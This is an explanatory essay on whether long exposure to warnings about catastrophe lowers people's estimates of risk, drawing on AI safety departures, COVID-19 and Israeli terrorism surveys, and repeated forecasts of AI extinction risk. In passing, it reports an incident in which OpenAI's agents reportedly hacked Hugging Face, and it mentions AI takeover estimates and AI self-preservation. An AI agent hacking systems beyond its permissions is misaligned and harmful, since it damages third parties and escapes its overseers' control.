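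Coxon still thought the danger was high. He told the BBC that failing to slow down soon carried "a strong chance" of ending humanity in the near term, according to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026). But BetaKit's *Are AI labs “gambling with our lives”?* reports that he was optimistic that a recent incident, in which OpenAI's agents had hacked the company Hugging Face, would make the labs more willing to cooperate on the pace of development. His departure would count as a staff loss, but he probably did more to draw attention to the danger in that week than in the previous three years.

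Mrinank Sharma is harder to classify. He had led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, and when he left in February 2026 he warned that "the world is in peril," as CNN (2026) reported, so he did not leave believing all was well. His public letter was about several connected crises, of which AI was only one, and he said he hoped to study poetry. Someone could read that hope as a sign of despair or exhaustion, but he gave neither as his reason, and a person can want to study poetry while believing the world is in peril.

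Others who left around the same time were worried about something short of catastrophe. City AM's *Should we be worried that AI’s referees are leaving the pitch?* reports that one of them, Zoë Hitzig, was worried about the private thoughts people confide to ChatGPT and what might happen once it carried advertising. Leaving over this is also a protest, but it isn't evidence of how likely she thought human extinction was.

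Some departures fit none of the four types. In *Reflections on AISI*, a research director at the UK institute said he was moving back to California for family reasons. He called the role his favourite job so far, and planned to start a nonprofit for research on making AI do what people intend.

None of these people said they had left because they now thought the danger was small. But someone who decides that AI is fairly safe has less reason to explain her departure publicly than someone who expects a catastrophe. She may just take another job, and newspapers won't report it. Resignation letters are therefore a poor guide to how often long exposure lowers people's estimates of the danger.

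They are also a poor guide to the people who stay. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported in February that most employees of these companies were still confident that they could manage the technology without great harm. Seven months later, Coxon said that many of his former colleagues were frightened. Both could be right, given how much happened in between, but neither gave a count. One kind of protest from inside has been counted. According to Future of Life Institute's *The most urgent warning shot yet*, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked for the "tools" to slow development down.

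### Death with dignity

People can also despair without leaving the field. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had been writing about the dangers of AI for about two decades when he published a post known as "Death with Dignity" on 1 April 2022. He wrote that humanity would not solve the problem of controlling advanced AI, or even try very hard. Since survival was out of reach, he argued, people should try to help humanity die with a little more dignity.

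He proposed measuring dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival, so each doubling of the odds adds one unit, or bit, of dignity. If the chance of survival is 1%, the odds are 1 to 99, and doubling them raises the chance to about 2%. If the chance is 50%, the odds are even, and doubling them raises the chance to about 67%.

These improvements are worth the same in dignity but save very different numbers of lives. If eight billion people are at risk, raising the chance of survival from 1% to 2% saves 80 million of them on average, and raising it from 50% to 67% saves more than 1.3 billion. Measuring progress in dignity gives someone who thinks survival is very unlikely a way to feel that her work still counts, much as meaning-focused coping does. It also suits people who would otherwise see no point in raising a tiny chance to one that is still tiny.

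The post's date, April Fool's Day, makes it hard to tell how serious it is. Yudkowsky included a question about whether it was a joke, and his answer left readers to decide. But he was clear that dying with dignity did not mean giving up, since giving up would not improve the odds of survival. He kept working on the problem, and in 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI.

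After twenty years of thinking about one danger, Yudkowsky thought it close to certain and was still campaigning against it. The case of one famous and unusually stubborn man can't establish what is typical, but it shows that someone can state a very high probability of catastrophe without withdrawing, and that public despair is a bad predictor of what a person will do next.

Rodriguez described a more moderate way to keep going. She divides the possible futures into those where humanity is doomed whatever anyone does, those where there was never a problem, and those where people's efforts decide the outcome. She is sad about the first group and works for the third. Suppose someone puts the three at 30%, 40% and 30%, and then bad news raises the first to 50% and lowers the second to 20%. Their estimate of the risk has risen sharply, but they have as much reason to work as before, because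 the chance that effort decides the outcome is still 30%. They should lose heart only if that chance falls.

Greenberg's version was blunter. Anyone who is certain that we are doomed is overconfident, and anyone who isn't certain has something to work on.

### Do insiders frighten each other?

Some critics think these people's fear comes from their social circle. In the San Francisco Bay Area, a person can work, live and eat lunch with AI safety researchers, then meet more of them at a party in the evening. In a 2025 essay for the magazine Asterisk, Ozy Brennan examined how cult-like groups had formed in the rationalist community, a social network that overlaps heavily with AI safety. One danger is that the same people can end up as each other's colleagues, friends and psychological support, which leaves nobody in the group well placed to say that things have got out of hand.

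A critic quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog complained that Coxon had warned of "extinction-level bioweapons" and attacks on critical infrastructure without explaining how they would happen. Coxon is not an expert on either subject, and the critic argued that technical people abuse the public's trust when they raise alarms outside their own field.

This is a fair objection to Coxon's estimate of the risk of extinction, but a weaker one to the rest of what he said. Someone who has trained models at two companies is well placed to describe how fast those companies are moving and how worried their staff are, even if he couldn't grow a virus in a lab.

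The argument that dread comes from the company people keep is also weaker than it looks. If sitting among AI researchers were enough to cause dread, Axios would not have found most of them confident. Employees also have reasons to feel less fear than the evidence warrants, since their salaries and shares depend on the work continuing. And how someone came to a belief doesn't settle whether it is true. Most people who fear lung cancer picked up that fear from those around them, and the danger is real.

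Still, Coxon's own account partly supports the critics. He thought that staff at OpenAI had not "deeply internalized" what was at stake, while staff at Anthropic understood the risks well. The two companies build similar systems, so the difference in attitude probably comes partly from whom they hire and what colleagues say to each other.

A selective fellowship could test fairly easily how much the milieu matters. If it accepts one applicant in twenty, it turns away many who were nearly as good as those it took. Its organisers could ask all applicants to estimate the risk on the application form and again a year later. If the people who got in had become much gloomier than the near misses, immersion would be the likely cause, though it might work through better information as well as through fear spreading among colleagues. If both groups had changed by the same amount, critics who blame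 the milieu would need another explanation.

### What respondents said helped

People in Greenberg's survey who had tried therapy, medication or talking to friends or family were especially likely to name these as the most helpful things they had done. The survey didn't test whether any of these worked, and people who feel better for other reasons may credit whatever they were doing at the time.

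Therapy can go wrong if the therapist treats the danger as a delusion. In a common exercise in cognitive behavioural therapy, a patient weighs the evidence for and against a frightening thought, such as that a friend who hasn't texted back no longer likes her. Greenberg thinks this exercise is useless for most people who work on existential risk, because they have already weighed the evidence and concluded that things look bad. One of the psychotherapist's six clients became more anxious and more alone because her previous therapist thought her fear of AI was irrational.

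Greenberg prefers a question he learned from the psychologist David Burns: if you had a dial that controlled how much fear you felt, where would you set it? Rodriguez said she would turn hers a long way down, though not to zero. She could want that without believing extinction was any less likely. For someone like her, successful treatment would reduce worry without changing how likely she says extinction is, and it might keep her working for longer.

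Several respondents said their anxiety fell once they started working on the problem, because doing even something small was easier to bear than dread. This fits evidence that people can often relieve depression by returning to activities they used to value, even before they have decided whether anything matters. The year-long study of young British environmental activists found something similar, but the activists' distress rose for the first six months.

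Greenberg mostly advises people already doing the work to spend less time on news and social media. He subscribes to a service that sends him one news story a day, and some days he doesn't read it. He suggests that AI researchers, who do need to follow events, pick a few sources they trust and check them at set times. For breaks, he recommends something they will be glad of afterwards, like walking the dog or ringing a friend, rather than an hour of reading about AI on social media.

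## What do repeated surveys during pandemics and terror campaigns show?

Over two years of the COVID-19 pandemic, people became less afraid of the virus and came to see infection as less dangerous, as it had in fact become. Their estimates of the chance of catching it rose in some places and fell in others. Israelis who lived through years of attacks also seem to have become less afraid, though some signs of stress got worse. Because the dangers were changing too, none of this shows that exposure by itself lowers how likely people say harm is.

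Pandemics and terror campaigns are still a better test of the effects of sustained exposure than nuclear war or extinction. They last for months or years, researchers have surveyed people about them repeatedly, and we can compare the answers with what happened.

### Catching COVID-19 and dying of it

The COVID-19 Public Experiences study surveyed people in the UK five times between March 2020 and April 2022. *Are you afraid of COVID‐19?* describes its separate questions about how likely people thought they were to catch the virus in the next twelve months, how harmful they thought it was, how scared and worried they were, and how often they thought about it. *Evolving concerns*, a later paper from the same project, reports that fear and perceived susceptibility rose and fell as the pandemic changed, and that both were lower after two years. People who were more afraid did more to avoid infection.

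British adults' stated probability of catching the virus seems to have fallen during long exposure to warnings. They had some reason to think they were less likely to catch it, since by April 2022 most had been vaccinated and many had already been infected. They may also have been too optimistic, because the Omicron variant was infecting huge numbers of people at the time.

In the Australian state of Victoria, estimates moved in the opposite direction. *What Drives Vaccine Uptake?* surveyed 779 people over almost two years, though not everyone answered every time. Through 2020 and early 2021, most thought they were unlikely to catch the virus. From mid-2021, many more thought they were very likely to, while the share who expected severe illness gradually declined. If the researchers had asked only how dangerous COVID-19 was, these two changes might have cancelled each other out.

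*Psychobehavioral Responses and Likelihood of Receiving COVID-19 Vaccines during the Pandemic* reports that the share of people in Hong Kong who considered COVID-19 serious fell from 97.4% to 77.2% over five survey rounds. The figure for their perceived chance of surviving an infection rose from 18.6% to 67.2%. People became much less pessimistic about the illness, but in every round about nine in ten thought they would probably catch the virus if nobody took precautions.

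Fear can also rise while the estimated likelihood of harm stays the same, which is the reverse of numbing. *Computationally-defined markers of uncertainty aversion predict emotional responses during a global pandemic* tracked 260 people. Their anxiety about the virus rose by 0.31 standard deviations, the severity of infection they expected by 0.47, and their protective behaviour by 1.24, a very large change. Their estimates of how likely they were to be infected did not change significantly.

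Fear didn't generally make people disengage, at least in the first months. In a panel of 2,232 people in six American states, described in *Influence of mental health on information seeking, risk perception and mask wearing*, distress and fear were associated with perceiving more risk and seeking more information. Even with three rounds of surveys, it's hard to tell which came first, because frightened people may read more news and the news may frighten them further.

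### When a lower estimate is correct

People who thought in 2022 that COVID-19 was less likely to kill them than a year earlier were almost certainly right. In England, the share of infected people who died peaked at 0.97% in January 2021 and had fallen to 0.06% by April 2022, according to *The real-time infection hospitalisation and fatality risk across the COVID-19 pandemic*.

The risk fell because vaccination and earlier infections gave people some immunity, doctors learned to treat the disease better, and the virus changed. Kirwan, Charlett and colleagues (2022), in *Trends in COVID-19 hospital outcomes in England before and after vaccine introduction*, studied 259,727 hospital patients and found that the risk of dying in hospital fell from 40.3% in March 2020 to 8.1% in June 2021. At any point in their stay, patients who had received two vaccine doses died at 56% of the rate of unvaccinated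 patients.

The chance of dying of COVID-19 is the chance of catching it multiplied by the chance of dying if infected. Suppose a woman in England faced the average risk of dying once infected. In January 2021 she thought she had a 20% chance of catching the virus in the coming year, and in April 2022 she thought it was 80%. On those estimates and the English figures, her risk of dying was about 0.19% on the first date and 0.05% on the second. She thought she was four times as likely to catch the virus, but she should have been about a quarter as worried about dying of it. Views in Victoria shifted in roughly this direction.

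People also learned that they had been too pessimistic. Most of the Hong Kong respondents were aged 18 to 44, and the great majority of people that age survived the virus even before vaccines. A perceived survival chance of 18.6% was far too low, and much of the later change corrected that error.

To find out whether exposure had made people complacent, researchers would need to check whether people's estimates of the danger fell faster than the danger itself. A woman whose estimate of her chance of dying if infected fell from 2% to 0.12% would have lowered it almost exactly in proportion to the average risk in England. Her estimate would still be about twice as high as it should be, even though she would seem to have stopped taking the virus seriously.

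### Did people tire of the rules?

The dispute over "pandemic fatigue" is about engagement, because the term usually means that people grow weary of protective rules and stop following them. Reicher and Drury wrote *Pandemic fatigue?* in January 2021, as England and Scotland began another lockdown. They thought the idea was badly wrong and pointed out that it had been used in Britain to argue for delaying the first restrictions in March 2020 and for loosening restrictions that Christmas.

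The case for a decline rests on 238,797 survey responses from 14 countries, collected between April and November 2020, and phone-location data from 124 countries that ran into December. Researchers compared each later month with the first month after a country imposed restrictions, allowing for changes in how strict the rules were. Reported avoidance of gatherings and of going out fell by 15%, or 0.76 of a standard deviation, within five to six months, then recovered slightly. The phone data showed a similar pattern in time spent at home. But mask wearing kept rising and was about one point higher on a five-point scale after seven to eight months.

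A better explanation than disbelief in the danger is that staying at home gets harder the longer it lasts, whereas wearing a mask soon becomes a habit. If people had simply stopped believing in the danger, they should have relaxed about masks as well. The fall in distancing also remained, though somewhat smaller, after the researchers allowed for the trend in deaths. This explanation is inferred from behaviour, because the researchers had no repeated measure of how tired people were or how much risk they saw.

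Reicher and Drury argued that more than 90% of people in Britain were still following the rules on hygiene, distancing and masks most of the time. They thought the public underestimated this because the news covers house parties, not people watching television at home. The big exception was self-isolation, which only about 18% of people who were infected or had been in contact with a case managed. Self-isolating requires an income, enough space and someone else to do the shopping. In the first lockdown, the most deprived people were as motivated to self-isolate as the most affluent but three times less likely to do it. In New York, where the city offered money, hotel rooms, food and even pet care, as many as 95% isolated.

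They were right about self-isolation. The BMJ's *The concept of "fatigue" in tackling covid-19* (2020) adds that the rate of self-isolation seems to have been low throughout the pandemic, so growing weariness can't explain the low rate. But their figure of 90% doesn't rule out a decline in distancing. A man who saw no friends in April and met one every fortnight in September could truthfully say in both months that he followed the rules most of the time, yet he would have lowered the average in the international data.

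Averages also don't show differences between people. *Trajectories of Compliance With COVID-19 Related Guidelines* followed about 50,000 UK adults over the first eleven months. Average compliance fell slightly by the autumn of 2020 and returned to about its original level in the second winter. Most commonly, people's compliance stayed high, but a minority complied much less after the first wave and never fully returned to their earlier level. If only a minority became much less compliant, it is misleading to describe fatigue as a natural human response to a long emergency.

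Other panels gave different results, perhaps because they covered different people and periods. Franzen and Wöhner (2021), in *Fatigue during the COVID-19 pandemic*, surveyed 400 young adults at the University of Bern and found that both their acceptance of the rules and their compliance dropped substantially between the first and second lockdowns. One of the main influences on their behavior was how they thought others were behaving. *Understanding the dynamics and interplay of public support and adherence* used six rounds of surveys, covering 20,475 people in the Netherlands, between December 2020 and March 2022. Support for the rules rose and fell with the severity of the pandemic, while adherence stayed mostly stable.

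People did feel weary during the pandemic. *Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale* measured this fatigue, including being tired of keeping informed, in surveys of 34,582 participants in Denmark and Germany. People who were more fatigued reported following health recommendations less. In an experiment with 1,584 people, the researchers manipulated how demotivated participants felt, and demotivation reduced their intention to comply.

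According to The BMJ, concern about COVID-19 in Britain peaked in March and April 2020, then declined and levelled off, but people's intention to follow the rules stayed high.

### Terrorism on the news

Hoffman and Kaire (2020), in *Comfortably Numb*, tested how people react to seeing several reports about terrorism in a row. They randomly assigned people to watch either one video or several, so the amount people watched didn't depend on how frightened they already were. They asked viewers about their feelings and political attitudes, and used software to read emotions from their faces as they watched.

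The longer people watched, the weaker their reactions became, though some videos contributed more to this than others. This is good evidence of habituation, especially because some of the footage was far more graphic than ordinary news, and very intense images should be among the hardest to get used to. But a weaker emotional response doesn't necessarily mean that viewers thought another attack was less likely. The experiment covered only one viewing session, so it can't show whether reactions would return to full strength a week later.

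Outside the laboratory, heavy viewing can have the opposite effect. *Mental- and Physical-Health Effects of Acute Exposure to Media Images* surveyed 2,189 Americans within three weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, and 1,322 of them again when the Iraq War began. The Association for Psychological Science's *Repeated Exposure to Media Images of Traumatic Events May Be Harmful* reports that people who watched four or more hours of coverage a day were more likely to have symptoms of acute stress, even after accounting for their earlier mental health. Frequent early viewing also predicted symptoms of post-traumatic stress two to three years later. Distress may have led people to watch more, but the most distressed viewers had clearly not become numb.

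Years of ordinary news may also affect people differently from a few shocking clips. Hoffman (2025), in *The Terrorism News Beat*, argues that most newspaper coverage of terrorism is too mild to make readers feel insecure. In one experiment he discusses, readers of a very negative article felt up to 12 points less secure on a 100-point scale than readers of a milder one. He drew a straight line through those two results and estimated that about two thirds of real coverage would leave people feeling secure. The exact share means little, because two results can't show whether the relationship is a straight line, and he set the boundary between secure and insecure at the milder article.

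More usefully, he points out that much of this coverage is about governments catching terrorists or preventing attacks. In his own experiments, news of effective counterterrorism reassured people. Someone who follows news about terrorism for years and becomes calmer may therefore have learned that the authorities are fairly good at stopping it.

Real attacks raise perceived risk and fear for some time. Researchers compared three successful and three foiled attacks in the UK and found that people saw more risk and felt more emotion for up to 130 days after the successful ones, though the effect of smaller attacks faded within a month. After foiled attacks, people quickly returned to normal. If people had been too numb to react, the size of the attack should have made little difference.

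### Israelis under attack

The Second Intifada, a Palestinian uprising that began in September 2000, exposed Israelis to terrorism for years. By May 2004 more than 13,000 attacks had killed 1,030 people and injured 5,788. Bleich, Gelkopf and colleagues (2006), in *Mental health and resiliency following 44 months of terrorism*, telephoned 501 Israelis that month and compared their answers with those of a different sample surveyed in 2002.

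| | 2002 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Felt their own life was in danger | about 60% | 47% |
| Felt depressed | 58.6% | 29.5% |
| Had trouble functioning | 22.7% | 15.4% |
| Average number of stress symptoms, out of 23 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Had few or no stress symptoms | 23.3% | 14.4% |
| Felt they needed professional help | 5.3% | 9.7% |
| Optimistic about Israel's future | 66.2% | 56.5% |

People felt safer and less depressed, but they had more symptoms of stress and were more likely to want help. Bleich and colleagues suggest that Israelis were both getting used to the attacks and being worn down by them. They also acknowledge that there may have been fewer attacks by 2004, and that people could see armed guards outside pubs and restaurants. Either would be a good reason to feel safer. The fall in the sense of danger is the closest result here to a fall in perceived risk, but a person who says her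 life is in danger may be reporting fear as much as an estimate of risk.

The longest series of surveys measured only fear. *Habituation of Fear* (Eran-Jona, Tiargan-Orr and colleagues, 2022) used 66 surveys of Israeli Jews between 2001 and 2019, with 37,190 respondents, covering seven military conflicts and the quieter periods between them. During conflicts, 23% said they were afraid of being physically injured, compared with 30% at other times, although the researchers had expected fear to rise during the fighting. Fear of the future was almost the same, at 48% during conflicts and 47% at other times.

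Fear also seemed to decline slowly over the whole period, in wartime and in quieter times, as habituation would predict. Eran-Jona and colleagues are cautious about this trend, with good reason. The series began during the Intifada, when attacks on civilians were especially frequent, so people had more to fear at the start. Each survey also questioned different people, and only about a quarter of those eligible agreed to take part.

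Habituation doesn't easily explain why people were less afraid during the conflicts, because a new war should bring back some fear even in people who had got used to the usual level of danger. Eran-Jona and colleagues suggest that the public trusted the army to deal with the threat, or felt a duty to be strong so that the enemy wouldn't win. They also suggest that people can better judge their chance of being hurt when a threat is concrete. That would be a change in perceived probability, which the surveys didn't measure.

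However, the share of people who strongly agreed that they were afraid both of injury and of the future was higher during conflicts, at 4.9% against 3.2%. These surveys left out Israel's Arab citizens. In 2004, Bleich and colleagues found that 16.9% of Arab respondents had symptoms that met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder, compared with 7.4% of Jewish respondents, although they had found no such difference two years earlier. Hoffman notes that Palestinians appear to recover less well from repeated political violence than Israeli Jews do.

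### Learning from a danger that others have survived

Israelis could find out from experience how dangerous the attacks were. A woman in Haifa might have believed in 2000 that she had a 5% chance each year of being killed or injured. She couldn't have learned much from escaping harm herself, because at that level of risk she would still have had an 83% chance of being unhurt after 44 months. But by May 2004 about one Israeli in a thousand had been killed or injured, and that figure would have given her very good reason to lower her estimate.

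Much of the fall in people's estimates of COVID-19's severity probably came from learning about actual cases and deaths. No such figures exist for a catastrophe that has never happened. If people's estimates of the risk of nuclear war or human extinction fall after years of warnings, that explanation mostly doesn't apply, and researchers need to ask what else changed people's minds.

The weakening of fear should carry over better. Hoffman and Kaire's viewers sat safely in a laboratory and looked at pictures of something that had happened to other people, which is similar to watching a film about nuclear war. Israelis who lived through several conflicts had also learned from experience that they could cope, and nobody has had that experience with extinction.

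The difference between masks and distancing may apply to other kinds of engagement. Ruth, the imaginary antinuclear campaigner, might keep up a small monthly donation for years after she has given up her ten hours a week. But a mask gives its wearer some protection straight away, whereas Ruth can't see whether her donation has made a nuclear war any less likely. People who kept wearing masks for eight months might not keep doing something whose benefits they never notice.

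Surviving one danger could also mislead people about a larger one. Someone who correctly learned between 2020 and 2022 that COVID-19 had become less deadly might feel equally calm about a new virus that kills half the people it infects, even though she could have learned little from COVID-19 about her chances of surviving the new virus.

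## Do people long immersed in AI risk state lower probabilities?

There is little sign that they do. People who work on AI risk put the chance of catastrophe much higher than other AI researchers do, and researchers who have thought more about the question give higher estimates. But these comparisons are between different people, so they can't show how anyone's estimate changes over time. A few projects have asked the same people more than once, but their published comparisons cover less than a year. These projects also asked for forecasts, not how worried people were or how hard they were working.

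### Who gives the high estimates?

In February 2026, the organisers of a meeting for leaders in AI safety and existential risk asked attendees to estimate the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and the nine answers of 70% or more pull the mean well above the median.

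The question didn't mention AI, and respondents understood "disempowerment" differently. One put the chance of extinction itself below 10% and thought a future in which humans had permanently lost power might not be bad. So the 25% is not a typical leader's estimate of the chance that everyone dies.

AI researchers in general give much lower answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. The survey asked 1,321 of them for the chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The research group AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but its *FAQ* still described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

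The leaders' median is five times as high, but years of exposure may not explain any of the difference. People who think AI could end humanity are more likely to make a career of preventing that, and organisers are more likely to invite them to such a meeting. One critic complained online that the organisers had chosen guests partly for sharing a particular set of views.

An audience at Harvard University gave even higher estimates, far above those of the AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before the event began, attendees put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5% on average.

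Comparisons within a single survey are a little more useful. In the 2024 version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, researchers who had thought more about the question gave a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought less. Perhaps thinking about the danger makes it seem more likely, or perhaps people who already find it likely think about it more. If attention to the subject lowered people's estimates, we would expect the opposite result.

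Seniority had little effect on the answers, but this is limited evidence about the effect of exposure, because someone can spend twenty years improving machine translation and hardly ever read a warning about extinction. Only about 10% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found a similar pattern among 111 AI experts. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.) He asked how well they knew AI safety ideas such as instrumental convergence, the theory that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek things like self-preservation. Those who knew this idea better were less likely to agree that people overstate AI's catastrophic risks (correlation −0.23). On a five-point scale of agreement with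 that claim, safety researchers averaged 1.57 and academics 3.27.

But Field measured agreement with statements, not probabilities. Someone who puts the risk at 5% could reasonably call it overstated if everyone she reads says 50%. Only about ten of his respondents were safety researchers, and most of those came from one fellowship. Field also had each participant read one of four short articles, some of them alarming, and their opinions barely changed. But reading a single article is a poor substitute for years of exposure.

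### Naming a worry without giving a number

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the surveys that find substantial concern about extinction. The team, at University College London, analysed 4,260 responses from AI researchers in the summer of 2024. Asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% of researchers named existential risk. Malicious use, misuse, misinformation and lost jobs all came up more often.

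The 3% is a share of people, and it doesn't show how likely they think extinction is. For example, Priya might think AI has a 15% chance of eventually wiping out humanity but write "misinformation" because she is most worried about fake videos in the next election. Her colleague Tom might give extinction a 1% chance but write "extinction" because he finds it so horrible that nothing else compares. The survey would count Tom, but not Priya, among those worried about existential risk, though her estimate is fifteen times his.

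So the result is compatible with the survey by Grace and colleagues, in which 47% of those asked the basic extinction question gave an answer of at least 10%. The question about worries is limited even as a measure of worry, because it shows which worry comes first but not how strong it is.

O'Donovan and colleagues deliberately did not ask researchers for probabilities. They argue that asking treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. This is a good reason not to treat a median of 5% as a measurement of the danger. But finding out whether people's estimates fall with exposure requires asking for them, however poor they are as forecasts.

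### Comparing one year with another

Older surveys seem to offer a way to check whether estimates have changed. In May 2021, Bensinger sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied (*“Existential risk from AI” survey results*). Their median estimates were a 20% chance that too little technical safety research would make the future drastically worse than it could have been, and a 30% chance that AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended would do so. The leaders' median of 25% in 2026 falls between the two.

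The results don't show that the field's estimates held steady for five years, because Bensinger's questions included futures that were merely much less good than they could have been, and different people answered them.

In 2017, Bensinger guessed that at least 80% of safety researchers at five organisations would put the chance of a disaster of roughly the first kind above 10%. In 2021, 11 of the 19 respondents who fitted that description (58%) did so. He thought the field had probably changed since 2017, but also that his guess might have been wrong. Nobody had asked the researchers in 2017, so there is no way to tell.

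The surveys of AI researchers also show an apparent decline. Between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT appeared and prominent scientists signed public warnings, respondents' mean probability of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome from advanced AI fell from 14% to 9%. This is weak evidence of apocalypse fatigue. When Grace and colleagues asked directly about extinction or disempowerment, the mean barely changed, from 15.7% to 16.2%. The median for "extremely bad" outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Each survey also drew a new sample, so the results can't show whether any one researcher became more or less pessimistic.

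### How an average moves when nobody changes their mind

Suppose that 100 people start working on AI risk in the same year. Half put the probability of catastrophe at 40% and half put it at 10%, so the mean is 25%. Ten years later, 50 of the 100 have left the field.

| Who leaves | Who remains | Mean estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50 worried, 50 sceptical | 25% |
| 40 sceptics and 10 worried people | 40 worried, 10 sceptical | 34% |
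| 40 worried people and 10 sceptics | 10 worried, 40 sceptical | 16% |

Sceptics might leave the field because they think other problems matter more, or worried people might leave because they are exhausted. Even if nobody changed their estimate, a survey of those who stayed for ten years would then seem to show that exposure had made people more frightened in the first case and more relaxed in the second.

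Departures can also hide a real change. Suppose the 40 sceptics and 10 worried people leave, and the 40 worried people who stay lower their estimates from 40% to about 29%. The mean among the veterans is then 25%, the same as at the start. A survey that reported only averages would show no change, even though most of those still in the field had lowered their estimates by about a quarter.

People who joined at different times may also differ. Someone who took up AI risk in 2010 had to seek out a subject that few others took seriously, whereas someone who joined in 2025 could read about it in the newspapers and apply for an advertised job. If only the very alarmed joined early, veterans today would give higher estimates than newcomers even if long exposure had lowered theirs somewhat.

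Recent burnout and resignations suggest that many people leave the field, but nobody has counted how many of them were worried and how many were sceptical. The high estimates that some studies found among antinuclear activists are hard to interpret for the same reason.

### The same people, asked again

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran for four months in 2022. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute report that 80 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) and 89 experts worked through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The organisers rewarded them for accuracy and persuasive reasons. According to Grace and colleagues, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters, 3% among AI experts and 4.75% among experts on existential risk in general.

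The tournament is poor evidence about fatigue. It lasted only four months, which participants spent reading arguments from people who disagreed with them, so anyone who changed an estimate may have been persuaded by a better argument. The organisers collected forecasts and reasons, not reports of how frightened participants felt or how much they were doing about the danger.

The institute's newer Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is more promising. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) describes a plan to question more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public for three years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that so far 264 of the experts and superforecasters have answered the same question twice, in summer 2025 and spring 2026. They forecast how much AI will have affected society by 2040, on a scale where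 credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

On average, participants did not expect less from AI after following it closely for nine months. The experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, 11% lowered it by more than one, and the rest changed it by one level or less.

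That is a judgment about importance, though, and a technology can be as important as farming without causing deaths. Of the panel's experts, 57.5% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. The published forecasts don't include how anxious the panelists were or how much time they spent on the subject.

In May and June 2026, the panel also estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would kill more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert's estimate was 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). If the institute asks again before the panel ends, it will have the repeated estimate that is missing now.

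The panel will need to keep the wording of its questions the same. One early question asked what share of panelists would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" path, and the average expert's answer was 23%. The institute's report first presented this as the probability of a rapid path, then changed the text after readers objected. The two can differ, because a person might think rapid progress very likely and still expect most of her colleagues to say it had not happened.

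Individuals' public statements cover longer periods, but they are even harder to compare. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano at 46%, from a 2023 post. That figure was his estimate of the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. In the same post, he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. If he were later to give 25% for a takeover, someone comparing that with the 46% could wrongly report that his estimate had almost halved, when it had risen slightly.

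People who tire of AI risk tend to stop publishing their estimates, so the longest series of estimates will come from people who stayed engaged.

### Is a lower estimate a tired one?

Even a perfect record of one person's estimates would need interpreting, because some changes are justified. *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, explains that a rational person may be able to predict which way her estimate will probably move, but the average estimate she expects to hold later must equal her current one. If she thinks she will probably say 20% next year, and almost certainly no less, she should not say 5% today.

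One of his examples, which he credits to Katja Grace, is a boat heading down a river. You think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead and a 10% chance that any waterfall there would be deadly, so your chance of dying is 8%. A mile downstream there will be a sign if there is no waterfall. Most likely you will pass the spot, see no sign, and raise your estimate to 10%. You could have predicted that you would probably become more worried, but your original estimate wasn't a mistake, because there was also a 20% chance of seeing the sign and dropping to zero.

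Someone who thought AI progress might stall will raise her estimate of AI risk as progress continues, even if she learns nothing about whether advanced AI is dangerous. Estimates can also fall for good reasons. Carlsmith points out that people who think a catastrophe is unlikely should usually expect to become less worried over time, as evidence comes in that they were right.

The panel's two scenarios suggest a way to separate these changes from fatigue. Suppose an expert agrees with the medians of 2% for slow progress and 10% for rapid progress, and considers only those two scenarios. If she thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance, her overall estimate is 3.6%. If a year of disappointing models lowers that chance to 5%, her overall estimate falls to 2.4%, though she still thinks rapid progress would be just as dangerous. Fatigue would be a better explanation if her estimate for the rapid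 scenario itself fell from 10% to 5% and she couldn't name any discovery, law or argument that had changed her mind.

### Should everyone calm down in 2028?

Valentine is one of the few people who have written about leaving the AI risk community after long immersion in it. In 2012 he co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on clear thinking and had close ties to people working on AI risk. He left in 2018 and later concluded that he had been using fear of the end of the world "like an addictive drug".

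In mid-2025 he published *Consider chilling out in 2028* on the forum LessWrong. He proposed that if the situation in January 2028 feels much as it did when he wrote the post, people worried about AI should seriously reconsider their focus on doom. Without denying that the danger was real, he complained that the alarm always seems to be rising, like a Shepard tone, a sound that appears to climb in pitch forever while repeating itself.

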